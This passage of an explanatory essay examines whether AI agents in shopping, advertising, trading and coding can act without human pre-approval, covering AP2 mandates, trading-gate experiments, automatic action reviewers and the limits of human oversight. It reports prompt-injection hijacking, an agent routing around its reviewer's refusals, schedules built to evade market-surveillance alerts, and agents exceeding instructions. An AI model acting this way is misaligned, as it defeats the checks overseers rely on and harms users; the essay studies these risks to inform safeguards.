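| Seller | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant |
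| Price | Not listed | $200 at most |
| Expiry | One hour | One hour |

Ordinary software, not an AI model, controls the screen where the customer reads these terms and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The software then signs both mandates digitally, so any later change can be detected. The mandates also specify the agent's own digital key, so another agent cannot use a stolen copy of them.

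The customer can now leave. When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, the shop sends it a signed checkout listing the item and price. The agent signs a final pair of mandates for that checkout and sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks that the seller and amount are within the customer's limits, then releases a token that can pay for this purchase. The shop checks the item and charges the card. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all this checking, even at a company that uses a language model for other parts of the sale.

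If the customer is present, they see the $199 checkout and sign it themselves, which is pre-approval. A customer who leaves has approved only a standing limit, in this case one pair of shoes within one hour. The protocol also allows broader limits, such as one payment a month for a year within a total budget of $1,000.

AI agents can't complete every purchase without the customer. A shop can ask the customer to step in if the request is too vague, for instance if it doesn't name a particular product. The card issuer can also demand proof of identity, as it can for any online payment.

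The $200 limit applies to each purchase, so an agent that used the mandates twice could spend $398. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse them unless it has proof that the previous attempt failed. Payment companies are allowed but not required to reject duplicates. Trading firms use a capital limit to prevent the same problem.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone gives an agent new instructions, for example by planting text on a web page, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might pay $199 when another approved seller charges $150, but the checks should stop it from buying a television.

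### What the bank sees

The payment mandate contains the seller, the amount, the card and a code that matches the checkout, but not the items, so the issuer can confirm that $199 is below $200 but not that the customer asked for gold sneakers. In September 2026 six banks called for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

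Agents also complicate fraud checks, because an agent may shop from a computer that the bank has never seen. AP2 lets the payment message show that an agent is involved. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

When an AI agent shops for a customer, there is usually time for the customer to approve the purchase. Someone waiting for a price to drop can usually confirm on a phone a few minutes after it does. Concert tickets that sell out in seconds are an exception, because other buyers may take them before the customer responds, much as rival traders can take a trade first.

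### Who pays for the wrong shoes

Nobody has settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but leaves the decision to the card networks.

If a shop accepts an order outside the customer's limits, the signed records should show which company failed to check. Blame is harder to assign when everyone follows the rules. In AP2's example, the size, women's 9, is in the product code that the customer approves but not in the product's title. If the screen shows only the title, a customer who wears size 8 could approve the wrong shoes, and every later check would pass. The shop would have delivered what it was authorized to sell, so the dispute would not fit easily into any of Visa's four categories of chargeback reasons. The example shop accepts returns for 30 days, so sending the shoes back may be the simplest remedy.

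Mastercard has not said who would pay for an agent's mistaken purchase either. On 17 September 2026 it launched a virtual card that an agent can use without asking before each purchase. The cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval at the checkout. Mastercard also keeps a record, called Verifiable Intent, of who authorized the agent and what it was allowed to buy. When Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, asked who would be responsible for a mistake, Mastercard pointed to this record.

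At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing a charge. A shopper's protection may depend on which card the agent uses.

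Few shoppers seem ready to give up the final decision. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers, 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions set in advance. The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned the survey, which Sataua reported in September 2026. Visa was still deploying its Intelligent Commerce product at the time. Meta's shopping agent leaves the final approval to the user.

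### Agents that plan ads and code that bids

Advertising companies use the word "agent" for two kinds of software. One plans and buys campaigns, which can take hours or days. The other works inside the auction, where the sample bid request described earlier allows 120 milliseconds. A language model that writes out its reasoning usually needs seconds, so it can set the terms of a campaign but cannot reason through each bid.

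Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and other advertising companies launched the Ad Context Protocol in October 2025 for planning and buying ad campaigns. An advertiser's agent might ask for 500,000 views among people likely to buy hiking boots in May, for no more than $5,000. The seller's agent replies with packages of ad space and their prices, and the advertiser's agent orders one. Staff on either side can approve the order before the campaign starts. This is close to how ad buyers once dealt with newspapers' sales staff.

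IAB Tech Lab's Agentic RTB Framework, first published in November 2025, covers the auction itself. It lets one company run its code, called an agent, inside another company's data center, so messages between them do not have to cross the internet during the auction. The agent does not have to contain a language model. It can propose a change, such as adding the viewer to an audience group or lowering a bid, and the host company decides whether to apply it.

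Budgets, maximum bids and inclusion lists can limit a planning agent just as they limit a human buyer. An agent could make inclusion lists more practical, because it could check thousands of websites much faster than a person. Somebody would still have to review a sample of its decisions.

### Customers' trading agents

Brokers such as Robinhood now let a customer's AI agent place and cancel orders, according to *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). The US market access rule still applies to these brokers, but FINRA's registration rule covers only brokers' employees, so a customer can describe a strategy to an agent without first passing an exam.

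It is hard to tell whether these agents trade well. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents on past data, in simulations or in live markets. Only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. An agent that trades often can look profitable in a test that leaves out these costs, yet lose money once it pays the spread.

TradeGauntlet tests whether controls can stop an agent's bad orders without blocking its legitimate ones. It simulates a market for one stock. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions in it with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model could send orders once a minute. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (a lot is a fixed number of shares) cheaply, or to act as a market maker while holding no more than 30 lots. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder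 about proper conduct.

The researchers compared sessions without order checks to sessions with one of two sets of pre-trade controls, which they call gates:

- The per-order gate rejects an order that is more than twice the quantity other traders typically show at the best price. It also rejects orders at a third price level on the same side, and orders that would trade with the agent's own.
- The aggregate gate adds a cap on the total quantity of the agent's open orders on each side.

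With a size limit of 20 lots, for example, the per-order gate alone would block one order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each.

Separate software looked for suspicious patterns after the orders went in. Neither model set off an alert on the buying task. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves, which happens when a new buy order meets the agent's own older sell order. These were the only alerts:

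| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |

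The gates brought the alerts to zero by rejecting self-trades, so the absence of alerts does not mean that the models behaved better. Across both prompts, the aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%. Of the 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on price levels and only 16 from the ban on self-trades. A firm could probably keep most of the benefit and lose less trading by loosening the price-level rule.

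The reminder helped Sonnet without detectably reducing its trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway, and the reminder only made it trade less. A reminder in a prompt is therefore a much less predictable control than a gate.

Nandi and colleagues also wrote a program to search for manipulative schedules that the models had not tried. In these schedules, a trader displays large orders to move the price and then cancels them. In a market that reacted strongly to displayed orders, a simple script that did this set off alerts in all 100 test sessions. With no gate, the search found a schedule that kept 81% of the script's benefit from the price moves and set off no alerts. It avoided them partly by resting its remaining order just outside the price range that the alerts covered. The schedules still lost money overall because the gains from the price moves did not cover their trading costs.

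On real Nasdaq price movements, the schedules found without a gate set off alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 tests. A new search on those prices found schedules that set off alerts in only three or four. A machine-learning detector caught all 2,400 sessions of the evasive schedules, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker. It had been trained on similar schedules, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar method. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design the manipulation itself, it refused in all 240 rounds.

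The results cover only two models from one company, in a simple market with no real money. But the 1,680 sessions cost $18.60 in model fees, about a cent each, so a broker could afford to run similar tests whenever it changes a model, a prompt or a limit.

These agents are also slow enough for people to approve their orders. If an agent makes one decision a minute and each review takes 20 seconds, a customer would spend a little over two hours reviewing decisions on a full US trading day. That is possible, but it would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

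### Orders that obey every limit

In the older systems, people turned their goals into numbers themselves. A trader who wanted to reduce risk chose the shares and the amount, and the software carried out the order. An agent receives the goal in words and chooses the numbers, so its action can pass every check and still not be what the person wanted. The last example below comes from PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), and the others are made up:

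| Request | Action within the limits | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy two good seats for under $1,000" | Two seats behind a pillar for $900 | The limits did not define "good" |
| "Reach young parents for $5,000" | Ads on approved cartoon channels | Mostly toddlers saw the ads |
| "Keep my house deposit safe" | 200 shares of a volatile fund, at the market price | The order was normal but the investment was risky |
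| "Find the lowest price" | A pact with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers | The pact may be illegal |

More precise rules can prevent some of these mistakes. In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes translating a firm's written policies into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and blocking any order that the software cannot prove follows them. This could work well for a rule such as "no trade above 10% of available capital". It would not help with "safe" unless somebody defined the word first. Rashie identifies the translation from English as the system's main weak point.

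AP2 has the agent repeat the request back before the customer leaves. This takes a few seconds and catches a misunderstanding before the agent buys anything, provided the customer reads the terms and the screen includes details such as shoe size.

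## Whether the precedent carries over to general AI agents

Agents that make payments, buy advertising or trade enter industries that already have spending limits, record-keeping and rules about losses. An agent that writes software, answers a company's email or runs experiments may work without any of these. Some writers nevertheless expect people to stop approving its actions because people are too slow, which is also why traders stopped approving orders.

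### The argument from speed

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen distinguishes tool AIs, which only give information or advice for a person to act on, from agent AIs, which act on their own. Branwen thinks people who let their AI act directly would outcompete those who didn't. An arrangement limited to tool AIs would therefore not last, even though it might seem safer to have people approve and carry out every action.

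If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. As AI improves, a firm gains more by removing the person and may eventually accept an AI that is worse in other ways.

Branwen also doubts that human checks stay useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the software to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

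*AGI isn't just a technology* later argued, as Branwen had, that agents are desirable because they can do things. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there". He also treats Knight Capital's loss as a natural result of keeping people out of fast trading. Knight did have people watching, but it lacked a working automatic limit.

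### Amdahl's law

Branwen's argument relies on Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing. If a share *p* of a job's time becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a coding agent works for 60 minutes and spends another 60 waiting for someone to approve its actions, so *p*, the share of the time it spends working, is 0.5. If the agent works ten times faster, the overall speedup *S* is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and the job falls from 120 minutes to 66. However fast the agent becomes, the job will take at least 60 minutes unless the wait for approval gets shorter.

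| Machine speed | Machine work | Waiting for approval | Total | Total without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 min | 60 min | 120 min | 60 min |
| 10 times faster | 6 min | 60 min | 66 min | 6 min |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 min | 60 min | 60.6 min | 0.6 min |

Removing approval makes the job twice as fast with the original machine and 11 times as fast with the machine that is ten times faster.

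The formula assumes that steps happen one after another and that waiting time is fixed. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to AI-assisted hardware design, notes that real work is not serial. A developer can run several agents at once and review one agent's work while the others continue.

The agent may spend most of the hour waiting for the developer to notice its requests. Suppose it makes 12 requests, and each time the developer takes 4 minutes and 40 seconds to notice and 20 seconds to decide. If the agent groups its requests into two batches, the wait drops from 60 minutes to about 13. The faster machine then finishes in 19 minutes instead of 66, and the developer still reviews every action. This works only if the agent can keep working while it waits for answers.

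Liang's model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgment as the part of a job that cannot speed up. If an agent cannot predict what its user wants in 10% of decisions, a job with 1,000 decisions needs the user 100 times, and a job twice as large needs them 200 times. A better agent lowers the percentage, but human work still grows with the size of the job. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and that an agent could avoid this growth by learning during the job.

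Removing human approval saves little time when another step is much slower. Liang points out that an AI system might design a drug in seconds, but the clinical trials would still take years. If a trial takes three years and its approval takes two weeks, skipping approval saves just over 1% of the total time.

### Competition without a deadline

Few coding, office or research tasks need approval faster than a person can give it. A developer who takes five minutes to approve a database change can still make the change. The pressure to drop human approval comes from the cost of reviewers' time and from competitors who skip approval.

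Human approval of an agent's actions can take considerable time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, of which 720 went beyond its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without permission. Reviewing those at 20 seconds each would take four hours, not counting the time a developer loses to each interruption.

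Supporters of Branwen's argument can fairly reply that trading had no fixed deadline either, and competition was enough to end manual approval there. But delays are unusually costly in trading, whereas a company that finishes a new feature an hour after its rival usually loses very little.

Small delays can add up over a year. Anthropic's business customers who replaced manual approval with automatic checks submitted about 25% more code changes, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of that difference may be because the most productive developers switched first.

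Approval can also save time. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) defends a slight delay when human input makes success much more likely. Suppose an agent working alone finishes in 6 minutes but fails 40% of the time, and each failure takes an hour to repair. The average time per task, including repairs, is 30 minutes. If approval raises the working time to 19 minutes but cuts failures to 10%, the average falls to 25 minutes.

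### Testing the conditions

Speed explains why the older industries wanted to drop pre-approval. They could afford to do so partly because of other conditions, which general agents meet only in part:

| Condition | Coding agents | Office agents | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow set of actions | Inside a sandbox | Rarely | When they only read and calculate |
| Losses measured in money | Often, but not for leaked data | Partly | Rarely |
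| Quick feedback on errors | Where good tests exist | Sometimes | Often not |
| Reversibility | Most code changes | Drafts, but not sent messages | Calculations, but not all lab work |
| A party that pays | Usually the company using the agent | Often unclear | Usually nobody |
| Enough similar cases | Common commands | Routine paperwork | Seldom |

Software can check the price and size of a stock order. A coding agent's commands are harder to check because it can type almost any command, and even a short one can erase a database. A sandbox limits what the agent can do. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands locally. In OpenAI's example, 93% of the actions stayed within such limits.

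Most coding mistakes are also easy to undo, because version control keeps earlier copies of developers' files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. But nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the irreversible share could be higher in office work. Claude classified each action separately, so the classifications don't account for how the actions fitted together.

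Office agents can lose money in ways that are easy to measure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Claude lost more than $1,000 running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A leak is harder to price, and a refund can't make the leaked document secret again. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that could let a specially written email expose confidential data without the user clicking anything.

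Errors can also build up before anyone sees a result. Liang calculates that if each step of a job has a 99% chance of being right and nobody corrects mistakes, 100 steps have only a 36.6% chance of all being right. By Liang's formula, keeping the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more requires a check every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if each step is 99.9% reliable. A more reliable agent can therefore safely work with fewer approvals.

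Tests catch many coding errors within minutes, but a research agent's wrong conclusion may go unnoticed until someone repeats the work. Discovery can be slow in other fields too. OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which its agents exceeded their instructions (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*; Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Two that it called critical came to light only months after they happened.

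Who pays is no more settled for general agents than for shopping agents. Gardhouse and colleagues add that harm may result from a combination of the model, its tools and its settings, so even finding the responsible company can be difficult.

Error rates are hard to estimate because serious mistakes are rare and varied. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic could test its automatic checks on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. A card network sees more cases of fraud than that every minute. The checks missed 17% of the 52, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

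The precedent therefore fits a coding agent in a sandbox fairly well. It fits an office agent that sorts invoices better than one that writes to customers. It gives little support for letting a research agent start a physical experiment without human approval.

### Replacing permission prompts

Coding is also where companies have gone furthest in removing approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require approval before every file change and command. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that this requirement meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

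In auto mode, file changes inside the project need no review, and a second AI model checks riskier actions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad action. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4%.

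In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, after an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command:

| Who would have blocked the command | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automatic check | 137 |
| Only the automatic check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
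| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers' blocking rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but these facts probably don't account for a gap this large. The gap is better evidence than the 97% approval rate for prompts in Claude Code, because most prompts are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

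Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because the two modes may attract different users, who may give their agents different work.

OpenAI made a similar change in April. With its automatic reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. Of the 720 actions in the example, the reviewer refused seven, and Codex found another way to proceed after four of those refusals. In tests on artificial cases of agents going too far, the reviewer caught 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer guarantees nothing and does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because that model could make a harmful request look innocent. Cursor, another maker of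 coding agents, also uses an automatic classifier.

People still decide some exceptions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In 1971, Credit Systems' computer similarly referred possible refusals to an employee.

People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about taste instead of safety, but a person who reads a plan at least considers the overall direction of the work. With experience, users shift from approving each action to interrupting the agent when needed. Anthropic's February study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared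 with 5% for new users.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The people left to supervise

The testers' poor results are consistent with the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied people in charge of automated factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including watching a machine that hardly ever fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

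Taking over from the machine is harder still. Operators lose skills they don't use, and they need those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its behavior, but someone called in during an emergency has no time for that. A developer who has approved commands all afternoon without reading the code is in a similar position when the program breaks.

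Bainbridge calls it an "impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Branwen starts from much the same problem and concludes that keeping the person eventually serves little purpose. Bainbridge instead recommends regular practice on real controls or a simulator, and suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

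Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim rather than correct.

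They suggest that a company rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, or ask them to write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. A reviewer who misses most of them needs a break or more training. Without such a test, the company may not know that its reviews have stopped working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any particular failure gets through.

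One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in a plan already under way. Much of their evidence that AI use weakens people's skills is preliminary or self-reported. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which suggests that some people do adapt, though the study does not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

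### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

If people cannot reliably approve each action, they need to be able to stop the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches will always work, because someone has to specify in advance what should trigger them. A trading firm can use a number as the trigger, such as $2 million of unwanted shares. A company could stop an office agent that sends more than 50 emails an hour, but that limit would not catch a single email that gives away a secret. A person can press a stop button without defining a trigger first, but only after noticing the problem, which Bainbridge's operators struggled to do.

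Stopping an agent can also do damage. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that undoing the work requires an earlier safe state to return to, and some actions leave none.

The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene in a "high-risk" AI system or stop it safely. Suppliers must design these systems for oversight, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly require the companies that use them to implement the suppliers' oversight measures. Many agents do not count as high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

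Bainbridge had a stricter rule for machines that can fail within seconds. They need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build them. An easier solution works for most office and coding agents, because their work can wait. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or keep deleted files for a month, which gives people time to notice a mistake while they can still reverse it.
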